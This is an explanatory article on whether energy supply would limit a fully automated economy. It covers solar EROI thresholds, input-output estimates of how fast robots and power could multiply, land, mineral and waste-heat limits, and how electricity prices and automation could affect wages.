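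On this measure, EROI must exceed 1 plus the population growth rate to keep energy per person steady, or 1.01 if population grows by 1% a year. With his other values, lasting growth from robots and panels requires an EROI of about 1.03. These thresholds are not directly comparable with published EROIs of 5 or 20, which cover a panel's whole life.

Lemoine's simulations mix the two by entering a solar EROI of 7.75, an average of published lifetime figures, into his own formula. With population growth of 1%, this implies that the economy uses only 0.15% of its energy to make panels, whereas a lifetime EROI of 7.75 implies about 13%. He also assumes that panels lose 0.5% of their output a year but are never retired, so 86% of their capacity remains after 30 years and most of it after a century. Both assumptions make the simulations too favourable to solar power, but they don't affect the proof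 that a threshold exists.

If panels last 30 years on average and robots last five, the equal-weights condition requires a lifetime energy return on investment (EROI) of about 1.6, counting the energy that goes into the robots. Published estimates for solar panels alone are well above this, but researchers disagree about what else to include in the calculation.

### How much energy solar power really returns

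Beck's estimates show how much the answer depends on what the accounting includes. They are for a Central European system that gets 80% of its electricity from wind and 20% from solar. The right-hand column assumes that a thirtieth of the equipment wears out each year.

| What the estimate includes | Solar EROI | Share of output needed to keep up with 1% population growth |
|---|---|---|
| Panels as installed | 15–25 | 5–9% |
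| Replacement parts and stronger grids | 10.7–16.0 | 8–12% |
| The same, with a 2-hour battery | 5.1–10.3 | 13–25% |
| The same, with a 1-hour battery and seasonal hydrogen storage | 2.9–6.8 | 19–45% |
| The same, with a 24-hour battery and no hydrogen | 0.7–2.3 | 57% to more than all of it |

The low EROI in the last row is for a battery much larger than overnight storage requires. A "24-hour" battery in Beck's sense can run at the panels' maximum output for 24 hours. Panels in Central Europe average only about 3 kWh a day per kilowatt of capacity, so this battery holds eight days of output. Storing two-thirds of a day's output for the night takes about 2 kWh per kilowatt, which is the 2-hour battery, and that leaves an EROI of 5 to 10.

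Solar panels produce more electricity in sunnier places. Beck gives 1,800 to 2,000 kWh a year per kilowatt of capacity in deserts, compared with 1,150 for a well-placed panel in Central Europe. By the same method, desert panels with enough storage for the night would have an EROI of about 6 to 13.

Winter is a harder problem because storing summer power as hydrogen and turning it back into electricity returns only about 35% of it. Beck calculates that if 15% of the year's electricity had to come from such a store, the country would need a second fleet of turbines and panels slightly larger than the first. This calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the hydrogen equipment, so it understates the energy that hydrogen storage would require. On the other hand, it excludes nuclear power, hydropower and fossil backup, and it doesn't account for machines that could stop work in dull weeks.

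Beck also finds an EROI of only 1.0 to 2.6 for renewables with gas backup. Those figures count the gas burned as energy invested, while most studies of gas power count only the energy needed to extract and deliver the gas. The figures show how much such a system depends on fuel, but they are a poor estimate of the energy solar panels return.

Other researchers are more optimistic about solar. In *Emerging consensus on net energy paves the way for improved integrated assessment*, a joint statement by 22 specialists, Delannoy, Auzanneau and colleagues write that electricity from fossil fuels often has a lower EROI when it reaches the user than solar, wind or hydropower, even when the renewable figures include about eight hours of storage. In Lemoine's literature survey, two studies estimate the EROI of a whole renewable system at around 5, while others argue that it is already fairly high and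 will rise as technology improves.

Some of the disagreement is only about how to count energy. Norway and Cavalié recalculated the EROI of US oil and gas in 2007. They got about 11 when they counted the fuel the industry burned on its own sites as an investment, and 15 to 24 when they counted it as lost production. They prefer the second method because it shows how much energy an industry takes from the rest of society. But that method works badly for a solar industry that makes its own robots and runs on its own power. Such an industry would take no energy from outside, so its EROI would be infinite even if it used up 99% of its output.

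These estimates leave out robots, which would probably change them little. At the high estimate, replacing an hour of human work takes 3.5 kWh, and building the robot adds about 0.6 kWh per hour when spread over five years of work. Even if a kilowatt of panels took 100 hours of work from mine to rooftop, robots would add about 400 kWh to the 1,700 kWh the panels take now. The EROI of rooftop panels would fall from about 19 to about 16.

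Every case in the table passes Lemoine's test except the one with eight days of batteries, which passes only in the upper part of its range. Passing is easier in Arizona than in Germany, and easier still if some of the machines can shut down when there isn't enough sunlight.

### How much a society needs

Many energy researchers think a modern society needs an EROI far above Lemoine's threshold. He collects estimates of 5, about 10 and 11, and one range from 1.1 to 15. Beck cites 7 to 10 as enough for an industrial society, though a fragile one. By that standard, Central European solar with overnight storage is borderline, and solar with hydrogen falls short.

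The evidence for these minimums is weak. Norway and Cavalié report that highly developed countries generally have an EROI above about 20 when the calculation covers the whole supply chain, including labour, but they call estimates of the minimum speculative. Rich countries have also had advantages other than good energy sources, and a correlation among today's countries can't show what a different economy would need.

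The arithmetic also counts against a sharp minimum EROI near 10. To deliver 100 units of energy, a society with an EROI of 10 must generate 111, and one with an EROI of 5 must generate 125. The second society needs 13% more power stations, a real burden but one that is unlikely to end industrial life. In today's economy the extra stations would also tie up workers whom hospitals and schools need, though robots would ease that shortage. The case for a minimum is much stronger below an EROI of about 3, because at least a third of all energy then goes back into the energy system.

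A high EROI does not guarantee growth either. In Lemoine's simulations, EROI can stay above the threshold while the economy shrinks, or fall towards it while the economy grows. EROI is even harder to interpret during rapid building. Delannoy and colleagues expect a fast expansion of renewables to lower the whole energy system's EROI temporarily, because the equipment takes energy to build upfront and returns it over decades.

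### Limits of the model

Lemoine's paper is unfinished. The December version describes a planned simulation that combines coal, gas, solar and climate damage, but the results are still blank. His completed simulations each cover a single energy source and omit the loop between robots and panels. There is a proof that growth through this loop is possible above a threshold, but no estimate of how far real factories are from that threshold.

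The proof also concerns a long-run path on which everything grows at a steady rate. It doesn't show how long an economy would take to reach that path from today's mix of fuels and factories, so it doesn't establish whether limited power would hold automation back for five years or fifty.

The model is also less automated than a post-labour economy would be. Its robots make only panels and other robots, while people do the rest of the economy's work. Human labour therefore holds back output per person, which grows only a fifteenth as fast as energy per person. If energy per person grew by 15% a year, output per person would grow by 1%. If robots did the other work too, output could grow as fast as the robots and panels.

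Lemoine also assumes that good sites for panels will stay plentiful for a long time, and his equations for panels and robots leave out minerals. That is reasonable for the first few doublings of today's solar fleet, but if robots and panels kept multiplying, they would eventually run short of land.

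## How fast an automated economy could expand its energy supply, and where it would stop

Lemoine's condition determines whether robots and solar panels can keep multiplying together, but not how fast. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimated the speed in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of articles, and summarised the results in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any work people can do, at a competitive cost. Binder assumes that AGI already exists and can control robots, and asks how fast it could use the factories, mines and power stations it runs to build more of them.

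### How input-output tables give a speed limit

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity aluminium smelters buy and how much aluminium aircraft makers buy. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables describe about 400 industries in 2017.

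Binder combines these tables with the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding an economy's maximum growth rate, which is how fast it could grow if it reinvested all its output in making more capital. An imaginary economy with two industries shows how the calculation works.

| To add capacity for one more unit a year of | Energy needed | Machinery needed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.5 units | 0.5 units |
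| Machinery | 1 unit | 1 unit |

Suppose this economy produces 100 units of energy and 50 units of machinery a year. Adding 50 units of energy capacity takes 75 units of energy and 25 of machinery. Adding 25 units of machinery capacity takes another 25 of each. Together these use the whole year's output, so the economy can grow by at most 50% a year.

Energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce the energy that was used to build it. In the example it is 1.5 years. Even if machinery were free, 100 units of energy could build only 100/1.5, or 67, units of new energy capacity in a year. So

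maximum growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ payback time.

The same rule applies to steel, machine tools and every other product used to make more of itself. The industry with the longest payback time therefore sets the lowest limit on growth. Actual growth is slower than that limit (50% instead of 67% in the example), because each industry has to supply the others as well as itself.

Binder's growth rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate. At a rate of 1 a year, the economy doubles in about eight months.

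### Energy is the slowest sector to reproduce itself

Binder calculated payback times for a US economy in which robots and computers do all the work. Factories run around the clock, and companies no longer have the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments they needed only for human employees. One version of this economy keeps today's fuels, and the other runs entirely on electricity from solar farms.

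| | Today's fuels | All-electric, with solar |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time, electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Payback time, machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback time, iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Payback time, computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 1.4 years |

With today's fuels, the slowest sector is oil and gas extraction, with a payback time of 41 days. That alone would allow a growth rate of 9 a year, about eight times the actual maximum, so no single sector sets the limit. Binder found that free energy would raise the maximum only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because the economy would still have to make its machine tools and steel. In the solar version, energy is the main limit. Its payback time of 19 months allows a growth rate of at most 0.64, not far above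 the actual maximum of 0.48.

Solar is slower because nearly all of a solar farm's equipment must be built before it produces anything, while a gas plant takes less to build and buys its fuel as it runs. But fast growth on fossil fuels could not last. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that people have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels of oil and could recover another 1.5 trillion. Building enough capital to double the economy would use 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and the remaining oil would not be enough to make the economy five times as large. Natural gas would run short when the economy reached roughly eight to ten times its current size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

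The solar figure is therefore the better guide to lasting growth, though it is optimistic because it leaves out construction delays. Batteries slow growth further. In an earlier version of the model, with equipment at projected 2030 costs, adding four-hour batteries to solar farms reduced the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.45. With nuclear power, the maximum was 0.50. In his August summary, Binder says an electrified economy would have "doubling times closer to two years than one", which seems about right for an economy that reinvests everything. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be three or four years.

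Solar output already doubles about every three years, and panels in sunny places generate as much energy as was used to make them in about a year. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, attributes the gap to labour and equipment, which cost much more than the energy used to make a panel. A solar farm therefore takes several times longer to repay its owner's money than to generate the energy used to build it. Full automation would narrow this difference by shortening the financial payback. Binder's solar estimate implies growth about twice as fast as the solar industry's today. It looks extraordinary because the whole economy would grow at that rate.

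### Getting there from today's economy

Those rates apply only once an economy consists mostly of industries that make machines, metals, buildings and power. These industries are small today. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output, but would make up 17% of an economy growing at the maximum rate, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

Binder modelled the change with a simpler table of 71 US industries, to find the investments that bring about fast growth soonest while people keep consuming as much as they do now. Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes little of them relative to what fast growth requires. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, grow the slowest of the important industries. They are already large, so diverting resources to them helps less, and power stations need a lot of capital.

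| Scenario, without construction delays | Utilities reach 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labour is free | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Machine labour has a cost | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same, with factories running day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Construction delays and a more realistic saving rate lengthen the first doubling to about four to five years, even with factories running day and night. If the economy invests half its output and new capital takes six months to enter service, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. If it invests 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

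If the whole world could match the US model, the first doubling of world electricity supply would add 28,600 TWh a year. That is more than the roughly 25,000 TWh in the high estimate for replacing all human work. Energy would then delay full automation by several years but not prevent it.

However, the transition model assumes the same mix of fuels as today. With that mix, generating another 28,600 TWh would emit about 13 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a third of what the energy sector emits now. Building solar farms instead would take longer. The model also leaves out the wait for permits or a grid connection, which can currently take up to ten years. Robots working at night could speed up construction, but not planning inquiries.

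The result depends only weakly on how much society invests at the start. In a simpler calculation, Binder imagines investors diverting part of today's output to a separate, fully automated group of factories that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13% of GDP each year, and in about twelve if they divert 0.1%. The difference is small because a group that starts smaller needs only a few extra doublings to reach the same size.

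### Robots that double every year

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated in 2025 that a robot workforce could at first double about once a year. In Binder's model, growth settles at about the same rate, and the number of robots reaches 20 million in roughly four years and hundreds of millions in eight. Epoch AI found that production of established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months, so the pace has some precedent, at least on a small scale.

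If robots doubled every year and solar-powered energy supply doubled every 1.4 years, there would be 32 times as many robots after five years but only about 11 times as much energy, or a third as much per robot. At first this would hardly matter, because the robots would use so little. Twenty million robots drawing a kilowatt each, day and night, would use 175 TWh a year, or 0.6% of present electricity consumption. A billion would use 31%, and by then energy supply would start to limit how fast the number of robots could grow.

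### A solar system designed to copy itself

The solar growth rate of 0.48 assumes panels like today's, which manufacturers build to last 25 years or more. An economy that doubles every few months benefits little from this, since most of its panels are always new. Binder therefore worked out how quickly a solar power system could generate as much energy as it took to build, if engineers designed every part to last one year and use as little material as possible. He developed the design with help from Anthropic's Claude.

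The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which robots would unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, around a hundredth of the weight of a glass panel. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One layer captures visible light and the other infrared. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The panel converts 25% of that to electricity, and dust, heat and wiring losses reduce the output by a fifth, to 40 watts per square metre.

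For each kilowatt that the system delivers continuously to a place 1,000 km away, it takes this much energy to build:

| Part | Energy to build |
|---|---|
| Panels | 43 kWh |
| Cables, converters and power line | 159 kWh |
| Batteries | 48 kWh |
| **Total** | **250 kWh** |

One kilowatt delivers 24 kWh a day, so the system takes about ten days to repay the 250 kWh invested in it. The payback time depends more on distance than on the panels. It would be four days if the factories stood next to the solar farm and 28 days if they were 3,000 km away.

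The batteries are iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return about 55% of the electricity they take in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium batteries. But their main ingredient is ore that costs almost nothing, and they need roughly a tenth as much manufactured material as lithium batteries for the same storage.

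Ten days is not yet the limit on growth, because it leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters and factories. Normally that hardly matters, since a smelter's construction energy is spread over decades of output. In a fast-growing economy, though, most smelters are only a few weeks old. Binder estimates that a lightweight aluminium smelting cell takes as much energy to build as goes into the aluminium it makes in 16 days. If the average cell is 19 days old, building it adds 16/19, or 84%, to the energy behind each tonne. Across all 36 manufacturing processes,

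payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × growth rate per day.

Faster growth lowers the average age of the factories, which lengthens the payback time and so limits growth. Setting the growth rate equal to 1 ÷ payback time gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day, a payback time of 19 days and a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in making materials and building factories raise the doubling time to 16 days.

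### What has to work for energy to double in weeks

Some of the equipment in this design is ordinary, and some does not yet exist outside laboratories.

| Part | What the design assumes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Power line | Aluminium cable on steel towers, at 500 kilovolts | Standard equipment |
| Panel | Two perovskite layers, 25% efficient, lasting a year outdoors | 28% in the laboratory, no large-scale production |
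| Battery | A year of daily use | A key catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests |
| Factories | Robots build most of them in two to three weeks | Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 168 days |

Perovskite panels are the best-known gap in the design, but it could tolerate panels that were inefficient or wore out early. If they were only 15% efficient, the system would need two-thirds more of them, which would add 29 kWh per kilowatt to the energy needed to build it and lengthen the basic payback time from 10.4 to 11.6 days. If the fleet doubled every 16 days, only 2% of panels would be more than 90 days old, so replacing panels at that age would add little to the number that had to be built.

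Slow factory construction would delay growth more. If every factory took 168 days to build, Binder's equation implies a doubling time of about a month instead of 16 days. He gets a similar figure, 32 days before counting construction delays, by assuming that the system's suppliers have as much machinery and as many buildings as they do today. The doubling time would therefore still be weeks if any one of these assumptions failed, but several could fail together. The lists of materials and the building times are also desk estimates, many of them by Claude, and nobody has built even a small version of the whole system.

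The 16-day doubling time is also a limit for the energy system alone. Robots, vehicles and chips have long supply chains and need precise manufacturing, and Binder thinks they could well be slower to multiply. The calculation is good evidence that physics allows energy supply to double faster than every 1.4 years, but it is not a forecast that any economy will double in 16 days.

Once growth slowed, disposable panels would make less sense. Supplying all the energy the world uses today would take about 520,000 square kilometres of this film, and replacing it every year would create some 50 million tonnes of waste. The energy needed to replace it would be manageable, because a system that takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it and lasts a year has an EROI of about 35, higher than the 19 Beck found for rooftop panels in Central Europe.

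### Storage, chips and customers

A reader of the series pointed out that four hours of batteries are not nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. The minimal design has more storage, about 12 hours of average output, which covers a night but not a week of cloud. If solar output halved for a week, the system would need another 84 hours' worth. If each unit of added storage took the same energy to build, the basic payback time would lengthen from 10 days to 24. Growth would be slower but still much faster than with today's panels. With lithium batteries, the extra storage would take far more energy to build.

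Another reader thought chip production would probably limit growth more than energy would. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for slow factories by building more of them. He said he had not studied the question in detail.

The objection is strongest for the first few years, while memory supply limits new AI servers to 25 GW a year. A year's worth of these servers could replace about 270 million full-time workers at the brain-based estimate of 0.4 kWh of computing per labour-hour, but only 44 million at the token-based estimate of 2.5 kWh. Replacing the world's 3.5 billion workers would take 13 years of production at the first estimate and 80 at the second if chip output and AI efficiency stayed constant, but both are increasing.

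Binder's model uses the brain-based estimate for computing. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which is part of the series, making robot bodies ten times as expensive and requiring ten times as much computing reduces growth by over 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. The economy still doubles every year and a half.

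A third reader asked who would buy everything, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Countries and companies would also reinvest heavily to keep up with rivals. Poor countries need more energy and goods, so a lack of demand is unlikely to stop the first three doublings, provided that people without wages have some way to pay. Continued demand is less certain after that. Growth to a hundred times today's output would probably depend on armies, data centres or other uses with no obvious limit, and it could stop because nobody wanted more.

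### If AI can't do all the work

All these growth rates assume that AI can do every job production requires. Binder acknowledges that current systems are not close to this. In an introduction to a repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo wrote that the analyses show that such an explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. This is fair, because input-output tables can show what machines could build if they could do the work, but not whether they will be able to do it.

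Binder argues that production could still grow greatly if a few tasks could not be automated. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works if most people can learn the remaining tasks. If those tasks require, say, experienced chip engineers, retraining millions of drivers and cashiers will help much less, and growth could stall well before then.

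Regulation could also slow the expansion, but Binder argues that governments would struggle to stop it, because any country that allowed it would become vastly richer than those that did not. His argument is more convincing for a few large countries with their own mines, chip factories and land than for small countries that have to import most of their equipment.

### How much land and sunlight there is

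Physical limits would eventually stop growth if nothing else did. A shortage of oil wouldn't by itself make 30 times today's GDP impossible, because sunlight could replace the oil. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* quotes the view that the world lacks enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using" to produce that much, which is clearly correct for oil.

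Shulman estimated that covering most of the Earth with solar panels as good as the best laboratory cells could supply about a thousand times the energy people now use. Some of the panels would be on floating platforms at sea, which would cost more and have to survive storms. Panels that deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre would give a similar result. The world now uses energy at an average rate of about 21 terawatts (21,000 gigawatts).

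| Area covered | Energy supply | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|
| All deserts, a third of the land | 2,000 terawatts | 95 |
| All land | 6,000 terawatts | 290 |
| All land and ocean | 20,000 terawatts | 980 |

These totals are too high because they treat every place as sunny. People also need most of the land for farms, homes and forests. Even so, there is far more land than automation requires. Supplying 25,000 TWh a year, the high estimate for replacing all human work, would take about 70,000 square kilometres of such panels, or 0.05% of the world's land. Today's solar farms leave gaps between rows and yield closer to 10 watts per square metre of ground, so they would need about 280,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Italy.

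An economy 30 times as large as today's would use about 11 times as much energy if the elasticity stayed at 0.7, and 30 times as much if it rose to 1. Solar panels would have to cover 4 to 10% of the land to meet that demand. This would be hard on wildlife and on anyone who lived there, but the energy needed is well within what sunlight could supply.

### Which minerals would run out first

Binder calculated how much of each scarce element his solar design would need at various sizes, and compared those amounts with reserves, the known amounts that can be mined at a profit. Dividing an element's reserves by the amount needed per terawatt gives the number of terawatts that could be built with them.

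| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts | Reserves | Supply when reserves run out | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 million tonnes | Under 0.19 million tonnes | 60 terawatts | 3 |
| Iodine | 9.1 million tonnes | 6.3 million tonnes | 70 terawatts | 3 |
| Tin | 1.2 million tonnes | 6.0 million tonnes | 480 terawatts | 23 |
| Copper | 88 million tonnes | 980 million tonnes | 1,100 terawatts | 53 |

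Caesium and iodine run out first because both go into the perovskite. Iodine is plentiful in seawater, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to find, but Binder expects engineers could design perovskites without it. These shortages could stop production of perovskite panels, but silicon panels use neither element.

Copper is a more serious problem because nearly every electrical machine contains it. By Binder's own numbers, copper reserves would run out before panels covered a fifth of the land. Including known deposits that are too costly to mine today raises the supply to 1,500 million tonnes, which would run out before panels covered 30%. Binder writes that copper would begin to limit his design only once panels covered most of the land, but that is true only if miners find and extract the 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes that geologists think may exist in total.

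The rest of the economy would need copper much sooner. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that doubling the world's stock of machines and buildings would take about as much again. If the economy grew to ten times its present size, miners would be digging ore with 0.15% copper, compared with about 0.5% now. At around 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and getting them out could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

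Aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, can replace copper in many uses. To carry the same current, an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one but weighs half as much, and motors wound with aluminium are around 1.3 times as large. Copper scarcity would make machines bulkier and somewhat more expensive, but is unlikely to stop an economy from growing. According to Binder, mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow overall growth only slightly.

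### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a motor, a chip or a lamp. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, today's 21 terawatts of energy use comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 3.9 watts per square metre. Climate scientists expect that this would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C.

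| Energy use | Heat per square metre of the Earth's surface |
|---|---|
| Today | 0.04 watts |
| 10 times today | 0.4 watts |
| 100 times today | 4.1 watts |

At a hundred times today's energy use, waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would, even if nobody burned fossil fuel. Energy use has grown by 1.9% a year since 2000, and at that rate it would take about 245 years to grow a hundredfold. If energy use doubled every 1.4 years, that growth would take less than ten years.

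The calculation applies directly to nuclear power, including fusion, because reactors release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. The sunlight that solar panels capture would have warmed the ground anyway, so panels add heat only if they absorb more light than the surface they cover. The difference is small over dark ocean but large over bright desert. If sand reflects 35% of sunlight and panels reflect 10%, each square metre of panel absorbs an extra 50 watts, more than the 40 watts of electricity it delivers. Supplying a hundred times today's energy from desert panels would then add about 5 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the planet.

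Shulman notes that panels on snow or ice would also warm the Earth, and that people could compensate by making other surfaces more reflective. Whitening roofs or bare ground would raise the heat limit but not remove it. Heat is a firmer limit than minerals because there is no substitute for getting rid of it. But it starts to matter only at tens of times today's energy use, and replacing all present human work would raise energy use by at most about 13%.

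### Data centres in orbit

Moving computers into space would avoid the limits on land and heat. In a suitable orbit, solar panels face the sun almost all the time and receive about 1,360 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground. The computers need no batteries for the night, and their waste heat goes into space.

The computers could shed that heat only by radiation, since there is no air or water to carry it away. A flat radiator at room temperature emits roughly 800 watts per square metre from its two sides. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need more than a square kilometre of radiators and about three square kilometres of solar panels, all of which rockets would have to lift.

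The first projects are very small tests. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and Google announced plans that month to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Even if orbital computing became cheap, robots, smelters and most other machines in an automated economy would still use energy and release heat on Earth.

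## Electricity prices, human wages and who gets the power

Expensive electricity could keep people in work long before an automated economy ran short of sunlight or copper. Employers compare the cost of a machine, including its electricity, with the cost of a worker.

### The electricity price that would save a job

On the high estimate, a machine uses 3.5 kWh to replace an hour of human labour: 1 kWh for its body and 2.5 kWh for its computing. At US$0.14 per kWh, that electricity costs US$0.49. The electricity alone would cost as much as a US$15 hourly wage only if the price rose to about US$4.30 per kWh, roughly 30 times higher. For a US$2 hourly wage, the matching price is about US$0.57 per kWh.

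| Electricity per labour-hour | Power bill at $0.14 per kWh | Price that matches a $15 wage | Price that matches a $2 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 kWh (low estimate) | $0.08 | $25.00 | $3.33 |
| 3.5 kWh (high estimate) | $0.49 | $4.29 | $0.57 |
| 15.6 kWh (70 million tokens a day) | $2.18 | $0.96 | $0.13 |

The last row uses the top of the range for AI. At $0.14 per kWh, the electricity would cost more than a $2 worker. That worker's advantage might not last, since a year of progress in chips and algorithms at the recent pace would cut the AI's electricity use to about 5 kWh.

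These prices leave out the cost of the machine, which matters more. A $20,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $2 an hour. Its AI adds $2.10 an hour at the middle estimate of $16.80 per eight-hour day, including about 15 cents for the data centre's electricity. Excluding all electricity, the robot and its AI cost $3.95 an hour, so a $15 worker becomes cheaper once power reaches about $3.20 per kilowatt-hour. With a humanoid at today's price of $100,000, the worker becomes cheaper at $0.87. A worker paid $2 an hour is cheaper than either machine even if electricity is free, so in poor countries the price of hardware protects jobs more than the price of energy does.

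Electricity sometimes costs several dollars per kilowatt-hour, but only for short periods. Works in Progress reports that running a clothes dryer can cost up to $20 at wholesale prices, which is $5 per kilowatt-hour. During such a spike, an employer would pause a robot or run it from its battery rather than hire someone for the afternoon. Prices could stay that high for years only if nobody could add supply, but on-site gas turbines can provide power for 18 to 22 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity costs alone are therefore very unlikely to save many jobs in rich countries.

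### Why people might keep jobs that machines do better

Scarcity could also protect jobs because a machine that is busy with one task can't do another. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this argument in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but points out that a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. The secretary has what economists call a comparative advantage in typing, because he gives up less by doing it.

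In Smith's main example, a fixed amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long doctor's appointment, or $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. If there isn't enough computing for both jobs, using it for the appointment gains $1,000 but gives up $2,000, so it is better to leave the patient to the human doctor, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

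Readers told Smith that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He answered that more AI would make society richer, and that a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, so using it for lesser tasks would never be free. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* also predicts that growing demand will keep computing scarce relative to human labour. Recent prices give this view some support. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out and the world had far more computing.

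The argument needs a limit that applies to machines but not to people, such as a shortage of memory chips, which people can live without. Smith accepts that energy doesn't fit, because people need it for food, heating and almost everything they buy. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford to live. Smith compares this with what happened to horses, which disappeared from cities when cars offered a more profitable use for the land under their stables.

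Smith doubts that energy will be the main limit, because chip factories keep getting more expensive for reasons unrelated to energy. He still favours laws to stop data centres from using too much energy and land. Capping their electricity would make energy a limit on machines alone, which would help protect jobs, but it would also lower output because useful machines would not be built.

### How low wages could go

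In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) argues that comparative advantage ensures that people can still find work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. He puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence level (the minimum needed to stay alive) at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Barnett's equation for output resembles Lemoine's, but it includes an input in fixed supply, such as land. Machines that can do any job count as extra labour. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more hour of labour adds to output, so it falls when labour becomes plentiful relative to the other inputs. The table applies this reasoning with Lemoine's weights (0.70 for labour, 0.25 for capital and 0.05 for energy) and assumes no new inventions.

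| Change in the economy | Change in wages |
|---|---|
| Labour, capital and energy all grow tenfold | None |
| Labour and capital grow tenfold, energy stays fixed | −11% |
| Labour and capital grow a thousandfold, energy stays fixed | −29% |
| Labour grows tenfold, capital and energy stay fixed | −50% |

Wages fall most when machines multiply faster than the buildings, railways and power stations they need. Barnett thinks this could happen because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US rail network would be a huge task. Wages could recover once the machines had built the missing capital. A fixed energy supply does much less harm to wages in this calculation, but only because the equation lets firms use less and less energy per machine. Real robots' energy use can't keep falling indefinitely, so the table understates the effect of a hard energy limit.

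Barnett expects inventions to hold wages up for a time, possibly many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, wages would keep falling as machines multiplied. In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of feeding a worker, because workers would die and labour would become scarce again. If machines can do every job, the lower limit on wages is the cost of running a machine.

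Competition for land between farms and solar panels could make food expensive. Feeding one person takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland on average. A solar farm on the same land, yielding 10 watts per square metre, would generate 175,000 kWh a year. At 3.5 kWh per labour-hour, that could power machines doing the work of 25 people, so a landowner interested only in income might well choose the panels. But the solar farms needed for machines to do all present human work would cover an area equal to less than 2% of the world's cropland, and many could go in deserts. Competition for land would therefore make food expensive only if machines did many times the work people do today.

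Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into tasks that growth depends on, such as producing energy, and tasks it could do without, such as hospitality. He finds that once machines can do all work and computing is abundant enough, they take over every task that growth depends on. A person's wage then settles at or below the cost of the computing that would replace them. Output keeps growing with the amount of computing but wages don't, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

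For physical jobs, Restrepo counts energy and computing together. The $20,000 robot and its AI cost about $4.40 an hour with electricity at $0.14 per kilowatt-hour, so a worker they could replace would earn no more than that. Expensive energy would raise this ceiling by making the machine cost more to run, but it would also raise the cost of living. If electricity went up by $1 per kilowatt-hour, a full-time worker could earn at most $7,000 more a year, while an average US home, which uses about 10,500 kWh a year, would pay $10,500 more for power. The worker would gain less if machines were more efficient, only $1,200 on the low estimate of 0.6 kWh per labour-hour.

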